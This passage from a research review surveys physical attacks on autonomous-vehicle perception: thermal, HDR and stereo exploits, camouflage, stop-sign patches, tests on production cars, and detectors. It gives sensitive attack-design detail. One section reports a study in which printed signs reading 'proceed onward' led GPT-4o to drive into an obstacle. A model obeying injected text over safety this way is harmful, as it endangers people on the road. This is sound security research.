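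A repeated pattern isn't always enough to fool the software. Earlier digital attacks spread repetitive noise over the entire image, but *DepthVanish* (2025) found that a patch with a simple repeated pattern left the predicted depth at 7.1 metres when the true depth was 7 metres. Repetition makes several matches about equally good, so the software may still choose the right one. The study's successful patterns probably work because they exploit pixel sampling to make a wrong match score best.

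Light can also cause errors in stereo matching. In *DoubleStar* (2021), strong beams and lens flare led depth software to treat separate bright spots in the two images as one object, which created a false obstacle nearby. Lidar times its own laser pulses, so it has no such matching step, but *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier spoofing attacks that injected false points into lidar measurements.

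### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. Long exposures preserve detail in shadows, and short ones in bright areas. Merging relies on the light staying constant between exposures. Domeke and colleagues aimed pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received more of it than others. On one home-security camera, the merged image was darker than with no added light, which ordinary glare would not cause.

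They compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured intensity and with randomly timed flashes to separate the effect of timing from that of brightness. An iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of its image brightness in 50.0% of frames when compared with steady light, and in 24.9% when compared with random flashes. For the security camera, the figures were 33.7% and 33.5%. Most of the other cameras became brighter or lost contrast in places. A camera without HDR merging also lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames, so merging doesn't explain every effect. In simulation, the attack weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres and changed the image by less than about 8% in daylight.

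The researchers then tested a parked car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 of 100 frames, but a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. The display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when something blocked the way, but during the attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a failure of detection, planning or control.

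### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect people by their warmth, which helps at night and in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found three weaknesses in how these cameras form an image (*The Heat is On*, NDSS security conference, February 2026). Each weakness let a heat lamp, whose radiation people can't see, hide a pedestrian or create a false one.

The first weakness is in contrast adjustment. When a scene contains a wide range of temperatures, a common method reduces to roughly

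brightness = 255 × (reading − lowest reading) / (highest reading − lowest reading).

Suppose the raw readings run from 7,000 to 8,000 and a pedestrian's reading is 7,800, which gives a brightness of 204. If a lamp raises the highest reading to 15,000, the pedestrian's brightness falls to about 26, close to the background. The lamp has this effect wherever it is in the picture.

The second weakness is in calibration. Every few minutes the camera estimates its own drift and subtracts it from later images. If a hot object is in view at that moment, the camera treats part of the object's heat as drift and keeps subtracting it after the object has gone. A human-shaped source therefore leaves a human-shaped mark, which can appear minutes later. The third weakness is that reflections inside the lens keep the shape of the heat source.

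The researchers tested the first two on a car travelling at 40 km/h. They ran three detectors on images from three cameras, and the table gives the results across the detectors.

| Camera | Pedestrians missed (%) | False pedestrians detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100 | at least 91.8 |
| FLIR Boson | 100 | at least 55.1 |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78 | at least 83.6 |

Some of these conditions favoured the attacker. To produce the false pedestrians, the team exposed two of the cameras to the heat source from half a metre away and the third from 3 metres. In an earlier outdoor test, it also set the Boson's contrast threshold to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures. But such scenes are fairly common. In a standard set of thermal driving images, 19% to 32% met the conditions for the first weakness, depending on the threshold. Reflections in the lens were much less reliable.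 At night they produced false detections in 61% to 100% of images when the camera stood still, but in only 24% to 76% when it moved at 2.5 km/h.

### Whether a more robust model would help

The attacks with patterns, pulses and heat exploit how a sensor measures the scene, so adversarial training doesn't address their cause. In the example above, the pedestrian loses 178 of 255 brightness steps. This change, like the one a sticker makes, far exceeds the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

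The choice of model still has some influence. In Bhupathiraju and colleagues' thermal tests, the detector YOLOv8 got worse more gradually than the other two as the lamp became hotter, perhaps because its training included changes in brightness and contrast. But changing the camera's processing had a much larger effect. A contrast adjustment that ignores suspiciously hot regions cut the loss of mean average precision from 50% to 4%. For HDR cameras, Domeke and colleagues simulated a filter that discards an exposure if it doesn't fit the others. The filter reduced the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%, though they tested it only with one of three exposures corrupted.

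*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks involving heat, similarly distinguishes attacks on the camera's processing from attacks that change the scene. It recommends controls in the processing against the first kind, and models that can handle plausible thermal shapes against the second. The processing controls also make a car safer when there is no attacker, because fences can confuse stereo matching, flickering LED lamps can disturb HDR merging, and direct sunlight can upset thermal calibration.

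### Camouflage on a whole car

Camouflage changes the scene and leaves the sensor working normally, so better training can help against it. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked models that combine images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view and locate vehicles in it. They covered a full-size Audi with a printed pattern and recorded 150 samples with a six-camera rig at various distances and angles. They did the same with normal paint and with an older camouflage.

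The model that the researchers used to design the camouflage missed the camouflaged car in 49.6% of the cases in which it detected the normally painted one. Three other models missed it in 42.1% to 64.4% of such cases, with a mean of 51.2%. Keeping the parameters secret would therefore have given little protection, although one of the three was a smaller version of the first model. The older camouflage, developed against ordinary image detectors, produced miss rates of 29% to 43%.

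These misses include cars that a model detected in slightly the wrong place. A detection counted only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half of their combined area. A box of the right size fails this test if it is shifted sideways by a little more than a third of the car's width, or about 65 cm, though a planner might well brake for it.

In simulation, the camouflage lowered the main model's average precision for vehicles from 0.618 to 0.191. Fine-tuning on 500 samples with the camouflage raised it to 0.615 under attack. A smaller model improved only from 0.285 to 0.479, still below the 0.721 it reached with normal paint. The training and test samples carried the same camouflage, so the models may have learned to recognise that pattern, and an adaptive attack with a new pattern might succeed. Compressing the images had weakened some query attacks, but it made this attack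 more effective. Strong JPEG compression lowered the main model's precision under attack from 0.191 to 0.113.

### Written signs that a model obeys

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Burbano and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested whether such a model would follow instructions on a sign placed in the scene. They blocked a small robot car's path with a second robot, so the right command was to stop. They added a printed sign with words such as "proceed onward" and photographed the scene in different positions and lighting. The table shows how often each model gave the command to proceed.

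| Model | No sign (%) | Sign on the obstacle (%) | Sign beside the route (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4 | 54.3 | 42.1 |

In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded that the sign suggested it was safe to proceed. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better ability to read text, so models that read better could be more vulnerable. Both models date from 2024 and neither was trained specifically for driving, so the percentages may not apply to current driving systems.

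These signs count as adversarial examples even though people can read them as easily as the model can, because a human driver wouldn't follow a poster's instruction to drive into a stationary vehicle. Training against small pixel changes is unlikely to help, since a more robust model would presumably still read the words correctly. A car also can't ignore all text, because it has to obey temporary signs at roadworks. It has to judge which signs have authority, and put avoiding obstacles ahead of obeying signs when the two conflict.

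### From frames to driving

Most of these figures are percentages of images, so, like the miss rates for stop signs, they are a poor guide to what a car would do. For example, pulsed light darkened the traffic cone in 23 of 100 frames. Suppose the detector missed the cone in all 23. If the misses were spread out evenly, a tracker that drops an object after six consecutive misses would never lose the cone. If they came in a row, at 20 frames a second, that tracker would lose it for most of a second, but a tracker that tolerates 40 consecutive misses would keep it.

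Lyu and colleagues broke down their simulated results for the camouflaged car by distance and by the car's direction from the observing vehicle. The table shows average precision for two of the six directions.

| Direction | 10 m | 15 m | 25 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.123 | 0.641 | 0.404 | 0.001 |
| 60° | 0.005 | 0.184 | 0.311 | 0.278 |

At 180°, the model almost never located the car correctly at 40 metres, but at 15 metres it did about as well as with normal paint. At 60°, it did worst at 10 metres, where there is least time to react. Each cell is based on only 40 samples, so the exact values are uncertain, but the results vary widely around the overall average of 0.253.

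Two of the studies went beyond single images. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' stereo attack triggered actual braking. Burbano and colleagues tested a simulated drone in a closed loop, meaning that the drone's actions changed what its sensors detected next. The drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris in 92% of runs when a sign on that roof read "Safe to land".

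## Tests of complete driving systems in simulation and in production cars

Few researchers have tested whether attacks make a whole vehicle do the wrong thing. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that measured how attacks changed a vehicle's behaviour. Their filter by journal and conference removed almost nine-tenths of the results, so the 21 papers are not a complete count of such work. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones. Most of the tests were run in simulators, where crashes cost little and injure nobody.

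A test run in a simulator isn't necessarily system-level. In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded or staged scenes, and its decisions don't affect what it sees next. *AD²* (2026) describes such tests as insufficient and uses closed-loop ones instead. Two other papers report component-level results from the CARLA driving simulator. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) put patches on simulated trucks, but only ran a detector on pictures of them. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports attack success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% against three vision-language driving models, based on the models' outputs for sequences of CARLA frames.

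Open-loop scores can also depend heavily on the scene. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners on one recorded drive. A random texture also scored 100% against one of the planners, without changing the collision rate. Across all the recorded drives tested, the optimised patch lowered another planner's score by at most 3.3%.

### Why the simulated car stopped

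In a 2023 study of stop signs, Wang and colleagues combined real camera footage with a closed-loop simulation. They printed full-size altered signs, placed them beside a road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They used at least 400 frames per distance band to calculate how often each detector found the sign. In the simulator, a program randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match those rates. The rest of the software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. The simulated car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

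The attacks were RP₂ (the method from Eykholt's group, extended to detectors) and two later ones, SIB and FTE. All three were white-box attacks.

| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign (%) | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | YOLO v2 | 71.2 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0 | 0 |
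| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 0 |

The attacks worked mainly on distant signs, so the tracker already held the sign when the car had to brake.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because YOLO v2 could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond the roughly 20 metres the car needs to stop from 35 mph. A later comparison in the same study includes only settings in which the car stopped for an unaltered sign, and it leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The result for the 71.2% attack is therefore probably meaningful only at 25 mph.

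The zero rates also depend on the car braking hard, at 6 m/s². When the researchers reduced this to 3.4 m/s² in a test at 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving program. At this rate the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to detect the sign from farther away, where the sign looks much smaller.

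### Attacks designed around the braking distance

In the same study, Wang and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could do better by taking the rest of the car into account. They made two changes to how the attacks select the sign sizes used to optimise a pattern.

The first change concerns how often the camera sees each size. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car travels at constant speed v and the camera records η frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent width is

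η × f × L / (v × s²).

The car therefore records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 20 to 40 pixels as it does while the sign grows from 40 to 80. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, so they took twice as many samples from the 40-to-80 range as from the 20-to-40 range. The redesigned attacks sample each size s in proportion to 1/s².

The second change limits the optimisation to distances that affect whether the car stops, from the braking distance out to where the detector would start to find an unaltered sign. An attacker needs rough figures for the car's speed, braking and detector, but not the exact tracker settings.

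The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Original | New sizes only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

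With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the overall effect is far too large to be chance. The 10% figure for YOLO v5 at 25 mph required an extra term that smoothed the pattern.

The average miss rate rose much less. For FTE on YOLO v5 it went from 41.0% to 62.3%, still below the 71.2% of the original RP₂ attack, which never made the car cross the line. A developer who ranked attacks by this average would therefore have ranked a harmless attack above a dangerous one. Within the range that matters for stopping, the miss rate averaged over the three attacks rose from about 31% to 69%.

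The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 almost always failed when the car was travelling at 25 mph and always succeeded at 35 mph. A car needs about 10 metres to brake at 25 mph, compared with about 20 at 35 mph, and the patterns worked less well close up.

Attacks designed for a detector alone sometimes succeed against a complete driving system. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing adversarial T-shirt designed to hide the pedestrian wearing it. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. The original shirt worked at closer range than the stop-sign patterns did. Between 15 and 20 metres, it hid the pedestrian from YOLO v2 in 86% of frames, while the original FTE pattern hid the stop sign from YOLO v3 in 13%.

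The simulation has one camera, no map and no second sensor, and it treats misses in successive frames as independent. Real misses tend to come in runs, because lighting and viewing angle change slowly. Long runs of misses would help a hiding attack defeat the tracker, so the original attacks might do somewhat better on a road than in the simulation.

### Stopping and steering three driving agents

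Wong and colleagues attacked three complete driving programs, or agents, that other teams had entered in a public CARLA competition, whereas Wang and colleagues had assembled their own driving software from parts. Wong and colleagues did not change the agents' code. The agents, called TCP, NEAT and Rails, drive using camera images, and TCP and NEAT also use GPS. The attacker placed a printed pattern in the simulated scene either to stop the car or to steer it out of its lane.

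The stopping attack worked against all three agents on a straight road. The researchers repeated the test three times against TCP and got the same result. A patch of random noise didn't stop the car, and neither did a patch optimised without correcting for how the simulator displays colours. Simulated daylight bleached the patches so much that the researchers switched off lighting effects on them. This favours the attacker, because a real poster would be exposed to daylight.

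The steering attacks failed at first. The patch was meant to send the car left into oncoming traffic on the straight road, and to make it go straight at a right turn. The patches changed the direction that the models predicted, but they didn't change the steering enough to take the car out of its lane.

Two parts of the software hindered the attacks. One was the rule that makes TCP and NEAT steer towards the next GPS point if the model's path leads too far from it. The other was a controller that calculates the steering command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and so can dampen a brief false signal.

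To separate the two, Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rules. TCP then left its lane, but NEAT still turned right correctly, probably because of its controller. In another test, they left the rules on and replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant left turn, which is more than any patch could achieve. The cars still stayed in their lanes. The researchers calculated from the competition routes that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

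The rules didn't prevent the stopping attacks, probably because they check the car's direction but not its speed. A similar rule against unexpected stops would be harder to write, since a car often has a good reason to stop where the route doesn't require it. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPS rules caused driving errors without any attack.

The stopping strategy carried over from one agent to another, but the researchers optimised a separate patch for each agent, with access to its model's parameters. The tests therefore didn't show that a single patch transfers between models, and they provide little evidence about what an attacker could do without knowing which software a car runs. They also covered only two locations, and none of the three agents used lidar.

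### Two pedestrians with a flower on their shirts

A false stop sign has to last long enough for a car to act on it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to do this with pedestrians who walk alongside the car. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the pedestrians' shirts, either whole on one person or split between two. They tested SimLingo because it was the only one of the 27 CARLA agents they considered that reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on when there was none.

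SimLingo never stopped for a supposed sign in ten runs with one pedestrian, whether the pedestrian walked or stood still. Two standing pedestrians also had no effect on whether it stopped. With two walking pedestrians, it came to a full stop in five of ten runs. The researchers conclude that an attack on the whole system has to persist over time and involve several people.

The control runs make it doubtful that the adversarial pattern had an effect. Two walking pedestrians with a plain camellia also stopped the car in three of ten runs, and two in ordinary shirts did so in one, compared with five for the adversarial pattern. Both differences could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.65 and p ≈ 0.14 by Fisher's exact test).

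On the surrogate used to design the pattern, the adversarial flower produced a stop-sign detection in 32.57% of images, compared with 0.66% for the plain flower. SimLingo, however, reported stop signs slightly more often with the plain flower. The pattern's advantage on the surrogate did not carry over to the agent, and the only effect left was that of a red flower looking a little like a stop sign.

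### Emergency braking and the driver

Most cars on sale have safety functions that these simulations leave out. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, added them to openpilot in a closed-loop simulation. To imitate patches, they directly changed the outputs of openpilot's model by amounts that earlier studies had achieved with real ones. One attack made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was, another changed the predicted curve of the road by 3%, and a third did both.

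The simulated car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios. Without safety functions, every attacked run ended in a crash or with the car out of its lane. This result measures the harm from an attack that always works, not how often attacks work. Openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them in the scenario where the car ahead braked to a stop.

The table gives the percentage of attacked runs in which the safety functions prevented an accident. The simulated driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and the command limits block unusually strong acceleration or braking.

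| Safety functions | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Emergency braking that relies on the attacked data | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |

Emergency braking prevented every accident in the attacks that falsified distance when it had its own sensor, but fewer than a fifth when it used the same false distance as the rest of the system. It helped much less against false steering, which can take the car out of its lane within a second or two. Drivers prevented 48.3% of those accidents when they reacted in 2.5 seconds and 77.5% when they reacted in one second.

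In the combined attack, the driver succeeded more often alone than with all the other safety functions. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. The command limits seem to be another cause, because adding them alone reduced the driver's success from 69.2% to 38.3%, and adding emergency braking then raised it. Either way, developers can't assume that two useful safety functions will work at least as well together as each does alone.

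### Four production cars on a parking roof

The early tests on production cars were demonstrations on a single car model each. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected "phantom" people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces to make driver-assistance systems react to them. Jia and colleagues reported in 2022 that their FTE attack had worked on one car, whose model they didn't name, and Sato and colleagues tested false signs on a Tesla in 2024. Jia's and Sato's groups tried each attack on a car only once.

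Wang and colleagues then compared four cars under the same conditions. The cars were four of these five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four, and call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both.

The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so they used transfer attacks. They reproduced three attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, and prepared each on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. All the patterns were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. There were five pairings of a car with a sign it could recognise, and six patterns for each pairing, which gave 30 combinations.

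The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign before the car passed it. These cars display a speed limit only after passing the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the new limit didn't appear after the car passed. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

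| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper (%) | Successful combinations out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, although it had supposedly fooled a production car. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2, but the same two methods failed to hide the speed limit sign from that car.

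Published transfer rates were therefore almost useless for predicting which attack would work on which car. Someone who found either of the two patterns could apparently use it repeatedly, so the low average shouldn't reassure C2's maker. Wang and colleagues told all the manufacturers about the results.

Three runs per combination leave each success rate very uncertain. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on such cars, though they come from only four cars and six patterns for each type of sign.

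### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the gap came from how the cars store detections. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position. C1 did not retain the detection in any trial.

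Wang and colleagues' conference slides illustrate why such memory hinders hiding attacks and helps appearing attacks. In their example, an attack always fails during the first half of the car's approach and always succeeds during the second, so its average success rate is 50%. An attack meant to hide a sign fails completely, because the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it. An attack meant to create a false sign succeeds completely, because the car stores the false sign in the second half.

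For a more general calculation, let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has about

m = d / (v × t)

separate chances. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each chance, independently, the probability that it succeeds overall is

pᵐ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for creating one.

With ten chances, these formulas give the 35% (0.9¹⁰) and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of the earlier example. Since real success rates vary with distance, Wang and colleagues multiply the rates for successive stretches of road. The RP₂ attack on YOLO v2 hid the sign in these shares of frames:

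| 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The average is 56.8%. If the car gets one chance every five metres (t is about 0.45 seconds at 25 mph), the product is 0.65%. Wang and colleagues know that one second is enough, but not the true value of t. They averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds, which gave 6.6%. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumed values of t, but it is far below 56.8% for every reasonable value.

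SIB has both a hiding and an appearing version, and the appearing version succeeds more often once memory is included in the calculation. In white-box tests on ordinary detectors, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. With memory included, hiding a sign succeeded 45.1% of the time and creating one succeeded 87.6% of the time. These rates fell to 12.4% and 64.2% when the attacks were transferred to six other detectors.

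These calculations probably exaggerate the difference, because they treat each chance as independent. The pattern, camera and light stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. In the extreme case, where an attack works either throughout an approach or not at all, the attacks in the ten-chance example would succeed 90% and 10% of the time, the same as their rates at a single moment. In the tests on cars, every combination gave the same result in all three runs, so success seems to depend more on how a pattern suits a particular car than on luck at each moment.

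Memory also can't explain why some cars resisted the patterns better than others. None of the six patterns fooled C1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any of them fooled was C2, which did have it. Differences between the cars' detectors must account for much, and perhaps most, of the result.

If a maker changes t so that the software has to see a sign for longer before storing it, a brief phantom is less likely to get into memory, but the car also has fewer chances to store a real sign that someone is trying to hide. The better setting depends on which error is worse, and that may differ between a speed limit sign and a stop sign.

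### How far the results apply to road driving

The low speed on the parking roof made it harder to hide a sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with 2.7 seconds at 25 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. The 6.67% success rate could therefore underestimate the rate in ordinary driving, even for the same cars and patterns.

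Other test conditions differed from those on public roads. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, when bright light makes signs easier to read but also makes fine patterns easier for the camera to record. The temporary signs weren't on any map, whereas on a public road a car could check a map and notice that its camera had missed a sign. The researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested do this for sign recognition.

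The attackers also prepared their patterns on two public models and didn't adjust them after seeing how the cars responded, although an owner with a dashboard display could do so. They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones comes from the formula and from tests on public detectors.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they didn't test. Without that brand, the share is between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even this lower range depends on each brand using the same system in all its models.

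The main limitation is that these functions assist a driver, so a successful attack only removed an icon from the dashboard. The stereo-camera attack that triggered emergency braking came closer to affecting the vehicle's motion.

Some tests in 2026 used physical vehicles instead of simulators but did not test what an attack does to a car in traffic. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a full-size Audi Q8 at three urban crossings. They altered a path-predicting model's 97 numerical inputs, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, by up to 0.05 each, which is 5 centimetres for a position in metres. These changes moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres, compared with an error below 0.08 metres without an attack.

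The predictions never controlled the Audi, so the test was open-loop. An attacker would also need access to the car's software, because a sticker can't change those numbers so precisely. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) let a model steer under attack, but they used small research robots at walking pace, and in most of their attacks the attacker already had access to the software.

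None of these tests involved a driverless taxi, and the results don't apply directly to one. A taxi with lidar, radar and a detailed map has more ways to notice a missing stop sign than a car with one camera, but the taxi has no driver to catch a mistake.

Operators and car makers could run much better tests than outside researchers can. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs. They estimate that 30 runs each would take at least ten hours, and the daylight would change too much in that time for a fair comparison. A manufacturer with a closed track can do the runs at the same hour over many days, drive at 25 to 35 mph, and record both the detector's output and the car's braking. It could then find out whether an attack failed because the detector recognized the sign, because the system kept an earlier detection in memory, or because another sensor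 or the map corrected the error.

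## Tests of attack detection, certified defences and redundant sensors

A developer can also protect a model without adversarial training. One program can check each camera image for signs of an attack, and another can clean the image before the model receives it. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer. Another sensor or a map may supply what the camera missed.

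### Attackers who know the defence

Most proposed defences worked in their inventors' tests but failed under serious attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined. Athalye and colleagues (2018) studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them made gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust, and the group found ways around all seven. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen newer defences they tested. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which recounts this history, describes a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

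A test can make a weak defence look strong. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of eight levels before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't give a standard attack a direction in which to change the image. The model looks robust but is about as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when running the model and ignore it when computing the gradient, which gives a good enough direction. If the defence makes random changes instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

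A defence is therefore credible only if it withstands an adaptive attack, but many tests still don't include one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models and found that earlier evaluations had mostly reused generic attacks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many tests with standard attacks rely on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, so an attack may fail only because the tester ran it badly.

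### Detecting an attack

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, measured how much attacks on cameras harm complete driving agents, and then built a detector for those attacks. They simulated three threats in CARLA:

- Poltergeist, in which sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture;
- SNAL, which adds ghost objects by changing each colour value by at most 4 or 8 of the 255 steps;
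- ESIA, in which electromagnetic interference puts coloured strips across the image.

The two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, combine cameras with other sensors, but the attacks targeted only the cameras. The attacker had no access to the agents' parameters and could not query them. Each agent drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic at 20 frames a second, with the attack applied to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame.

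The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives the scores under attack, with the larger budget for ghost objects and the most severe interference.

| Agent | Attack | Every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
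|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Transfuser | Ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser | Coloured strips | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser | Blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser | Ghost objects | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser | Coloured strips | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, and Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions. Those limits also made Interfuser run out of time in runs without an attack.

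Most of the other scores are hard to interpret. Interfuser scored higher in some tests with interference than without any, and strips on every eleventh frame lowered Transfuser's score while strips on every fourth did not. Sahu and colleagues report one score per setting, all on one route, and the simulated traffic varies from run to run. The damage from continuous blur is far too large to be chance, but a single collision could account for the difference between a score of 42 and one of 70.

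Their detector checks for inconsistencies among images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. It reduces each image to 64 numbers. One part of the network compares the cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. The detector then labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. The researchers trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another.

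The new detector labelled every test example correctly, compared with 98.1% for CyberDet, an earlier detector. A simple measure of image sharpness detected all the blurred images but none of those with ghost objects. The new detector took 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation graphics card, and CyberDet took 0.26. At 20 frames a second, a car has 50 milliseconds per frame, so the delay is negligible.

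A perfect score on this test is weak evidence of protection. The detector was trained on the same three attacks, so the test doesn't show how it would label a fourth. The attackers also didn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attack adapted to evade it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is plausible for blur and interference, but the ghost objects are a digital attack, and an attacker who can set pixel values could optimise the pixels to evade the detector too.

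The detector raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal examples in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but would also let brief attacks through. Sahu and colleagues did not run the detector together with a driving agent, and they leave the response to an alarm, such as a safe stop, to future work. If the car stopped at every alarm, an attacker could stop it by triggering one.

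### Cleaning the image

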